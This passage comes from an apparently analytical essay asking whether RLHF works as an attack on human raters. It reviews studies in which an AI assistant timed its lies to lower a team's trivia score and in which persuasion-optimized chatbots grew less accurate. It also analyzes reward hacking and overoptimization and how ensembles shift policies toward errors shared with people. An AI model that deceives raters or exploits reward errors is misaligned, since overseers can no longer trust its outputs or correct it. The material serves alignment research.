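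The leaderboard coefficients give a rough idea of how much style could affect a vote. Suppose the better of two equally long answers would win 60% of the time. If the worse answer were one unit longer, and the whole length coefficient of 0.249 reflected voters' preference for longer answers, the better answer would still win 54% of the time. The worse answer would need to be about 1.6 units longer to win half the time. A length effect of this size would mostly change votes between answers of similar quality, but a policy that gained a little each from length, citations and agreeing with the user could overcome a larger difference in quality.

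## Attacks built on a model of people and then tried on people

Leaderboard votes show which answers people like, but not how far a deliberate search could sway people. Researchers in vision science, psychology and political science have run such searches. They looked for inputs that would change the responses of a model standing in for people, then tried those inputs on real people. None of these experiments is RLHF, but they test whether inputs found using a model of people also work on people, which the case for transferred exploits depends on.

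### Images that people misread

The attacks on digit classifiers counted as successes only if a person could still read the altered image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) examines whether such alterations affect people at all.

The researchers used ten neural networks trained on ImageNet photographs as their surrogate. They added a layer that blurred each image roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the center, so that the alterations couldn't rely on detail people couldn't see. They then altered photographs of cats until the networks classified them as dogs, and photographs of dogs until the networks classified them as cats. They did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage.

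Thirty-eight people took part. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons to say what it showed. On average, people made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals.

The researchers added two controls to test whether poorer image quality could explain this result. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount of distortion but breaks its connection to the picture. People were still less accurate with the original alteration than with the upside-down one (p < 0.001 for pets and vegetables, p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes). In the other, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered toward "dog". For all three pairs, they chose the intended answer significantly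 more than half the time, which poor image quality can't explain.

The effect was far from universal. With pets, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the upside-down controls. The images also generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked, so the experiment could use those unhurried judgments as the correct answers. Elsayed and colleagues point out that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need a better source of truth than people's own labels. Wen and colleagues had the same problem with text and dealt with it by using questions with known answers.

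The researchers also altered one cat photograph using between one and ten networks. The result looked more like a dog when they used more networks. This is an informal observation of a single picture, but it fits the idea that exploits that work on several surrogates are more likely to work on people.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used networks of a single design and hardened some by training them on altered images. They then altered photographs from nine animal categories, changing each image by at most 30 units in total. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 units apart on this scale, and random noise of up to 30 units doesn't change what people report seeing. They recruited 119 people online and showed them each image for 200 milliseconds.

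With alterations built on a hardened network, people failed to name the original animal in about 90% of their reports. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size built on an unhardened network had almost no effect on people, although they easily fooled other unhardened networks.

This contrast is the study's most useful evidence on transfer because the network design, search method and task were the same and only the hardening differed. The search found artifacts when run on the unhardened network, and changes that people responded to when run on the hardened one. The match was still incomplete, since people typically needed about twice as much alteration as a separately trained hardened network to be equally affected.

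It is less clear that the viewers were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues counted a report as an error if it differed from the original photograph's label. But if an alteration gives a dog a cat's ears and eyes, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. The cap on alterations rules out replacing the whole picture, but not adding recognizable features. The effect was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse. However, even 800 milliseconds is too short to establish what a careful viewer would say.

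Other work limits how far these results generalize. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that people and networks share some sensitivities, but that the alterations affect networks far more. People also differ from one another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) searches for images on the boundary between two of a network's categories, to find pictures that different people see differently. It then uses a limited amount of behavioral data to fit networks to these differences. Exploits of a reward model may likewise fool only some raters.

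### Games against a model of the player

The image networks learned from labeled photographs, not from the responses of people doing the task. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used a procedure much closer to RLHF. They recorded how people played simple games and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, and afterwards had the adversary play real people. As in RLHF, training directly against real people would have been too slow.

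There was already evidence that such networks make good surrogates. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) found that a network of this type predicted people's choices in a two-button task better than standard learning models did.

In the first game, the player repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to make the player favor one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game. It learned to give the other square its rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw most of them.

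The 157 players chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate. If an unmanipulated player would choose each square equally often, the adversary shifted the surrogate's choices by 26.4 percentage points and people's by 20, a transfer ratio of about 0.76. This is an unusually direct measurement of transfer to people, though the 50% baseline is an assumption based on the equal numbers of rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect on people may have been smaller partly because the players differed from the people who supplied the training data.

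They also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, instead of the network fitted to people. When they ran this adversary against the network fitted to people, the preferred square's share was only 58.1%. The comparison was simulated, but it suggests the original attack depended on what the surrogate had learned about people in particular.

Players who favored the preferred square weren't necessarily making a mistake, because from what they could see, it often did give better rewards. The second game gives a clearer measure of mistakes. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the current player's responses. Players made an average of 11.7 errors over the whole session,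 about 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001).

In the third game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The researchers trained another adversary against the same surrogate model of people to make the two players' earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap than random repayment did.

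The surrogates in these experiments had at most ten units in their main layer, so a very small model can guide an attack, at least in a game with a handful of possible moves. The researchers kept them small because they worried that the adversary would push a larger network into situations missing from its training data, where it would predict people's behavior poorly. Over-optimization produces artifacts in RLHF in the same way. For cases in which people don't behave as predicted, the researchers proposed collecting their responses, retraining the surrogate and repeating. Greenblatt used a similar cycle to repair reward models, but here it would make the surrogate more useful for steering people.

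*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to advice from an AI assistant. Twenty-five teams of three university students each answered 25 trivia questions alongside the assistant. Team members saw one another's answers and the assistant's, discussed them, and then divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score depended on how many points it had given to whoever was right.

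For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the remaining 15, it chose when to lie. Its lies repeated the wrong answer of the teammate with the best record so far, if that teammate was wrong in that round. To choose its moment, it used one of two models of how trust changes:

- **A cognitive model**, used with 12 teams, in which trust depends on counts of past successes and failures. The researchers adapted it from earlier work on trust in robots.
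- **A data-driven model**, used with 13 teams, in which a neural network predicts how people will divide their points.

Teams scored significantly lower under the data-driven attacker than in their own first ten rounds (p < 0.01), while the drop under the cognitive-model attacker could have been chance (p = 0.12). The two attackers' effects also differed significantly (p < 0.05). According to the paper's abstract, both "can effectively harm the human team", but these results support that only for the data-driven attacker. With only 12 teams, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect from the cognitive-model attacker.

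A better model of people may not fully explain the difference. The data-driven attacker tried to minimize the team's score and planned five rounds ahead. The other tried to maximize the loss that the assistant itself caused, with an added term that restrained its lying, and planned to the end of the game. The experiment also had no assistant that lied equally often but at random, so some of the damage may have come from worse advice rather than well-timed lies.

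Teams facing the data-driven attacker gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers as the rounds went on, but by then they had already lost points because of the attack. Seeing the correct answer after every round gave them an advantage that raters usually lack. The researchers also had four language models assign the points, using the records and chat logs of the same games, and the attack lowered their scores too. Replacing human raters with AI judges would therefore not necessarily remove this weakness.

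### Replies chosen for persuasion

The experiment with materials closest to those of RLHF used a reward model, language models and ordinary conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

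The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling that scores replies by predicted persuasion instead of predicted preference.

With two Llama 3.1 models, using the reward model to choose replies shifted opinions by a further 2.32 points on average (p < 0.001). For the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without the reward model, even though GPT-4o is thought to be far larger. For models that had already gone through a company's own post-training, the reward model made no detectable difference in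 one study and added 0.80 points in the next. The researchers think those models' replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Choosing the best of 12 replies is light optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 1.6 nats per reply by the best-of-n formula. People's opinions still moved in the direction the reward model predicted, so this much optimization did not just exploit errors in the reward model.

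The replies also became less accurate. A language model with web search rated the chatbots' factual claims, and in a sample its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Shift in opinion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
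| Model learns to imitate the most persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Prompt tells the model to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73 | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The effects of imitation and made-up information on opinion could both be due to chance. Adding more made-up information did not persuade more people, which suggests that false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than the cause of it. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims.

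Persuasion was, however, associated with the amount of information. Selecting replies with the reward model added 1.15 factual claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. Across persuasion strategies, each extra claim corresponded to about 0.30 points of additional persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably also selecting for other qualities. This estimate is rough because a relationship found across strategies may not hold for individual replies.

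The reward model learned what changed people's minds, and accuracy fell as a side effect, though nobody had trained it to favor inaccurate replies. Participants may have discounted replies that contained false claims, but not enough to cancel the gain in persuasion. A reward model trained on preferences could have the same side effect if raters favor detailed replies and rarely check the details.

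The last row of the table shows a much larger change that came from a company's own training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but to differ in their post-training, and the newer one was more persuasive and less accurate. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to tell whether a reward model was responsible. The newer version is separate from the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, which came out about a month later.

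Companies can run similar experiments on many more people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model, used it to train a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements, and ran an A/B test of the result. The procedure is nearly the same as RLHF, except that the reward model predicts clicks instead of preferences. But people may click because an advertisement describes something they want or because it promises too much. A rise in clicks would therefore show that the reward model had captured what gets people to click, but not whether the advertisements misled them.

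### How much carries over to RLHF

These experiments show that inputs found by searching a model of people can also work on people, even those who did not supply its training data. Sometimes a very simple model was enough. The experiments don't show how often an ordinary RLHF run finds such inputs, because the researchers were deliberately looking for them. The same kind of search can also fail to find anything that affects people, as it did with Gaziv and colleagues' unhardened network.

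The experiments also differ in how closely their surrogates resemble a reward model and in whether the people whose responses changed had made a mistake.

| Experiment | What the surrogate learned from | Was being moved a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief images (Elsayed and colleagues) | Labeled photographs | Yes, judged by people with unlimited time |
| Images from hardened networks (Gaziv and colleagues) | Labeled photographs | Unclear |
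| Choosing between squares | People's choices in the game | Not clearly |
| Pressing a key or holding back | People's responses in the task | Yes |
| Trust game | People's investments | Only if the player could have foreseen the low repayments |
| Trivia with a lying assistant | How people divided their points | Yes |
| Political conversations | Changes in people's opinions | Not in itself |

The largest effects in these papers, such as the 90% of changed reports and the 20-point shift toward one square, come from tasks where being influenced isn't clearly a mistake. In the key-pressing task, where the mistake is certain and the paper reports the size of the effect, there were about two extra errors in 350 trials. The 90% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often raters could be made to accept false answers.

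Time pressure explains only some of the results. Elsayed and colleagues' images mostly stopped working when people could look longer, and the key-pressing task depends on quick reactions. But the political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants could leave after two exchanges. In a follow-up on conversations with GPT-4o that didn't use the reward model, 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained after a month. So extra time may protect raters from mistakes that a second look would reveal, but it will help less when checking a claim takes knowledge or research.

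The difference in intent matters mainly because it affects what the search could be rewarded for. The adversary in the key-pressing task could succeed only by causing errors, and the trivia assistant's reward rose as the team's score fell. An RLHF policy can also earn approval by improving its answers, and training should favor that when it is easier than misleading raters. These experiments are therefore closest to RLHF on tasks that the policy can't do well, such as Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which the training code cut off most of each story.

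## How the mix of errors changes with stronger optimization and better reward models

Searching for outputs that a reward model scores highly can turn up ones that fool only the model, ones that also fool people, or ones that are actually better. The mix depends on how strong the selection is and what kinds of errors the model makes. A small statistical example shows how, and which assumptions the result depends on.

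### A score with three parts

Suppose the reward model's score for an output is the sum of true quality Q, shared error C and private error P:

$$S = Q + C + P$$

A rater's judgment of the same output is Q + C. Suppose also that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. For normal variables, the expected value of one part, given the total, is the total multiplied by a fixed slope. The slope is the covariance of the part with the total, divided by the total's variance. Because the parts are independent, the covariance of Q with S is just the variance of Q, so

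$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=t] = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(C)+\text{Var}(P)}\; t$$

The same formula gives the expected values of C and P, with their own variances in the numerator. Each part's expected value is the score multiplied by that part's share of the total variance.

Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and each of the two errors has a variance of 1. Among outputs that score 6, quality then averages 4 and each error averages 1, so raters judge them at 5 on average. Best-of-n reaches an average score of 6 with about 85 outputs.

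Raters share half of the reward model's overestimate at every score. At a score of 12, quality averages 8, each error averages 2, and human ratings average 10. Stronger selection makes all the errors larger without changing the mix, and human approval keeps rising. But approval eventually fell in the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, so at least one of these assumptions fails under strong optimization.

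### Heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, rather than because all of them are fairly large.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this does to selection. They write the score as true utility V plus an error X, keep only the outputs that score at least t, and let t grow. If X and V are independent, X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, then

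$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The selected outputs have very high scores but only average utility. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and utility has no upper limit, mean utility grows without bound. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies whether or not people share the reward model's error, though they don't address that question. If the error private to the model is the heavy-tailed part, hard selection picks mostly artifacts, and everything else in the score, including the raters' judgment, falls back to its average. If the shared error has the heavy tail, quality falls back to its average while raters strongly approve of the outputs.

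In an invented example, the variances are still 4, 1 and 1, but one output in 10,000 contains a quirk that adds 20 points to its score. A batch of 100 outputs will lack the quirk 99% of the time, but a batch of 100,000 will contain about ten outputs with it, and one of those will score highest.

| | Best of 100, no quirk | Best of 100,000, quirk fools only the reward model | Best of 100,000, quirk fools raters too |
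|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Raters' judgment | 5.1 | 3.1 | 23.1 |
| True quality | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Over this range, a fixed bonus has the same effect as a heavy-tailed error, though it isn't strictly heavy-tailed. Quality falls equally in both cases, because the winner only has to beat about nine other outputs that have the quirk. Raters notice something wrong only if the quirk doesn't work on them.

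Private error seems more likely to have extreme values than the error a reward model shares with people, since people mark down nonsense that the model may score very highly. But this is a guess about typical cases, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that under strong optimization, a few anomalous outputs at the top of the reward distribution can determine whether training makes a policy more or less agreeable.

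The result also depends on how heavy the tail of quality is. In earlier theoretical work described in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when quality has a heavier tail than the error, but as the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

The usual drift penalty doesn't protect against a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies that achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. Best-of-n is less vulnerable because it can only choose among outputs the starting policy has written. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026)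 finds that for a broad class of reward distributions, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, which rules out the severe form of the problem.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. Both kinds of error are part of the score, so a heavy tail in either would normally appear in the scores. A gradient search for high-scoring texts found none that a policy could use to raise its average reward much. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

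The researchers could not search everything. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found shows that some newer reward models make extreme errors that people would not, though ordinary training would rarely reach these errors.

Even when the error has light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to keep improving quality if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1. Outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, get a random error with variance 4, and all others are scored without error. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the very high scores belong to middling outputs, because a large error is much more common than exceptional quality. Average quality therefore stays in the middling range however strong the selection is.

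Something similar could happen with either kind of error. If raters judge good answers accurately but vary widely in how they judge plausible wrong ones, strong selection will favor those wrong answers that they happen to rate highly.

### Scaling laws with a reward model as the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters, which let them measure over-optimization in far more detail than anyone could afford with human raters. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the large model's scores, which they called the gold reward.

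They express the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, counted from zero at the start, follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes how fast the reward rises at first and β how quickly the gains wear off, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both how far a developer can usefully optimize and how much there is to gain. In reinforcement learning the peak comes at

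$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood optimization for longer. More training data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between training score and gold reward as one with 1.2 billion.

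This paper also gives the formula for the simple normal case, in a version with only quality and noise. Gao and colleagues connect the formula to α, since a fixed fraction of the selection goes to noise from the start. They attribute β mostly to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data, because the normal case alone cannot make the gold reward fall.

These results can't show whether outputs that fool the reward model also fool people, because the gold model stands in for both the human rater and the true quality of the output. Every disagreement between a small reward model and the gold model counts as private error, and the shared error is zero by construction. If the gold model had learned from OpenAI's labelers to score confident wrong answers highly, a policy that exploited this would have appeared to improve.

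Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a separate source of over-optimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They call this the main limitation of the work, and their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The gold model could also be too lenient about artifacts, because it belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the small models and might make the same scoring errors, including ones any person would notice.

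The scaling laws establish that a policy's reward model score can keep rising after the labeler no longer rates its outputs well. Together with the fall in human approval that Stiennon and colleagues observed, this suggests that harder optimization against a fixed reward model shifts the mix of errors toward artifacts.

Later work has extended the formulas without bringing people back in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as

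$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and the best of that many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm. Beyond a divergence of about log M, the labels hold no further information for the policy to use.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. It implies that increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the ground truth, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

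### Why repairs should raise the transferred share

Fresh human labels remove exploits that fool only the reward model, but not those that also fool raters, so a larger share of the remaining exploits fool people. Other fixes that reduce errors specific to the reward model should have the same effect, such as training it on examples of its own mistakes or combining several reward models into an ensemble.

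We can use the three-part score to estimate how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer averages five reward models with independent private errors, which cuts the variance of that error from 1 to 0.2. The table compares the best of about 85 outputs in each case.

| | One reward model | Average of five | No private error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Shared error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
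| Private error | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Transferred share of the error | 50% | 83% | 100% |

The share of error that transfers to human raters rises steeply. Shared error also grows slightly in absolute terms, because selection that used to act on private error now acts on the rest of the score.

More labels would have much the same effect as averaging, because a reward model will probably still learn any bias that many raters share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues.

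Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra reward of β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages. Even then, retraining does not reduce the part of the loss that comes through α, and the formula does not include the labeler's own errors.

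Ensembles have a further limit, because reward models may share errors that no rater makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all J judges have in common and a part u of its own. The variance of the error in their average score is then

$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding reward models to an ensemble shrinks only the second term. If half of the private error in the example were common to all the reward models, averaging five of them would reduce its variance from 1 to 0.6, not to 0.2. The transferred share would be about 63% instead of 83%. So an exploit that works on an ensemble may still not fool people.

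Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the error they share, because that error affects them all in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect it, because one could relabel any part of the shared error as true quality without changing any score. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks answers.

### Testing the argument on ensembles and other repairs

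Coste, Anwar and colleagues report the most favorable results for ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. To combine the five scores, they used the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30%. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The two cautious methods, which take the ensemble's lowest score or penalize disagreement within it, showed no over-optimization in best-of-n, while plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a drift penalty, but only a twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed.

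This is good evidence that ensembles remove private error. It can't show which errors remain, because Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the ground truth. They also flipped the labels at random, so the experiment contained no systematic rater error for a policy to exploit.

*Helping or Herding?* came to a more cautious conclusion with real human comparisons. For this paper, researchers at Google pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

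But every member of the ensemble failed to penalize some habits. In a task about helpful answers, the share of outputs formatted as lists rose from roughly 8% in the human comparison data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

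These habits fit the prediction that ensembles leave shared errors in place, but their origins seem to differ. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training pushed both far beyond anything in the data. Lists were about equally common in the answers that raters preferred and rejected, so the labels don't explain why all the reward models scored them highly. People might still have liked the lists, since in the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues they chose the more structured answer about as often as reward models did. *Helping or Herding?* used larger AI models as judges, so nobody knows which of these habits human readers would have liked.

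More recent reward models still have many errors in common that people don't share. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Averaging reward models would not remove a bias they have in common. By this measure, reward models were still far from the point where people share all their remaining errors.

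Experiments from 2026 show that after a reward signal is repaired, policies shift to exploiting whatever errors remain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several AI evaluators at once improved at first, and its reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. With extended training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, declined. This accuracy was measured against known answers rather than another model's opinion, but the evaluators were not trained to imitate any particular raters.

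Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, come closest to showing a fix that replaces one kind of error with another. They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every token to keep the policy from padding its answers. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

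People disliked padding in the controlled pairs, and Wen and colleagues list assertiveness among the things that win raters' approval. If both findings apply here, the repair replaced padding, which fools only the reward model, with assertiveness, which also fools people. This is only an inference, because Lamparth and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers. A length limit also leaves less room for hedges and reasoning, which could account for part of the result.

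Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published methods for removing such biases. None came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted the optimization pressure elsewhere. Most developers test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of outputs. The researchers prove that scores on such a set can't be used to distinguish these two outcomes, even if the testers know the true quality of every output. The researchers recommend optimizing at least two policies against the repaired model and tracking several habits at once.

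There is therefore good evidence that repairs leave errors that reward models have in common, and that policies move to those errors. The claim that the remaining errors fool people more often is still a prediction, because none of these experiments had people judge wrong outputs before and after a repair.

### Fewer exploits, but more convincing ones

People can be better off even when the transferred share rises. A better reward model also rewards more of what is actually good, so a policy can earn a high score by producing better outputs. In the table above, averaging five reward models cut the total error from 2.0 to 1.3 and raised quality from 4.0 to 4.3, even as the transferred share rose from 50% to 83%.

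The case is stronger if the original reward model measured quality poorly. Suppose it gave quality only half weight but the raters' biases full weight, as one might expect if biases are easier to learn. With the same variances and amount of selection, quality would average 2.8 and the shared error 1.4. Switching to the improved model, which gives quality full weight, raises quality to 4.3 and lowers the shared error to 1.1. Raters are then misled less than before, although most of the remaining error is the kind that misleads them.

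Both examples assume that outputs differ a lot in quality, but they differ little on a task that the policy can hardly do. If the variance of quality is 0.25 instead of 4, replacing one reward model with the average of five raises the quality of the selected outputs only from 0.4 to 0.5, while the shared error rises from 1.6 to 2.0. Total error still falls, but raters overrate the selected outputs by a quarter more than they did with one model. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was close to this situation, since the policy rarely had enough of the story to find the right answer.

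Developers are also unlikely to hold the amount of optimization fixed. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, a reward model with a smaller β lets the policy move further before the gold reward peaks, and developers who saw no artifacts would be encouraged to optimize further. In the simple normal case, this does no net harm because quality grows along with the error. But many tasks have a limit on quality. Once a policy correctly answers every question it can, more optimization can only make its remaining wrong answers more appealing.

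Removing the shared error requires a different method. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a parameter for how strongly each rater favors a feature, such as length, and tries to separate that preference from the rater's judgment of quality. The developer has to suspect the bias beforehand, because the feature must be named in advance. The votes alone can show only how biased each rater is relative to the others, not how biased the whole group is, just as an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error common to all its members.

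## Whether RLHF is rightly called an attack on raters

The case for calling RLHF an attack on raters has five premises:

1. The reward model learns from the labels of the people who will judge the policy.
2. Training searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly.
3. Some of the outputs it finds score higher than their true quality warrants.
4. Those same outputs also fool the raters.
5. The raters see them.

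If all five are true, RLHF is a surrogate attack like those on image classifiers, with people as the target.

### Which premises need evidence

The first two premises hold by construction in standard RLHF, because the reward model learns from raters' labels and training raises the score it gives the policy's outputs. The only gap is that the people who judge the policy may not be those who supplied the labels, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

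Whether some outputs score higher than they deserve is an empirical question, but it would be surprising if none did. A reward model without exploits would have to avoid overrating anything the policy could write, and searches have found badly overrated outputs even for a model at the top of its benchmark.

Whether raters see an exploit depends on the developer, because people mostly see outputs from policies that the developer chose to keep. Developers catch obvious artifacts more easily than subtle falsehoods, so this selection reduces the number of exploits that reach people but raises the share that fool them.

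The remaining premise is that the exploits fool raters. A rise in raters' errors after training is not enough to show this, because training can make outputs harder to judge without any exploit, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers. For RLHF to count as an attack, raters must accept the particular outputs that the reward model overrates.

The evidence supports calling RLHF an attack on raters only for some habits and tasks, so the claim should be that RLHF sometimes works as one. A low success rate doesn't rule out the word "attack", since researchers also use it for image attacks that rarely transfer. But under this weaker claim, a developer can't infer that an exploit will fool people because it fooled the reward model, and has to test it on people.

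### A proxy that fails when optimized

Goodhart's law explains many of the same failures without assuming a target or an attacker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier.

The regressional mechanism needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone will get some who play badly. The extremal mechanism appears when optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the causal mechanism, the proxy and the goal share a cause, as when informative answers also tend to be long, and raising the proxy alone doesn't help. The adversarial mechanism requires a policy that manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do.

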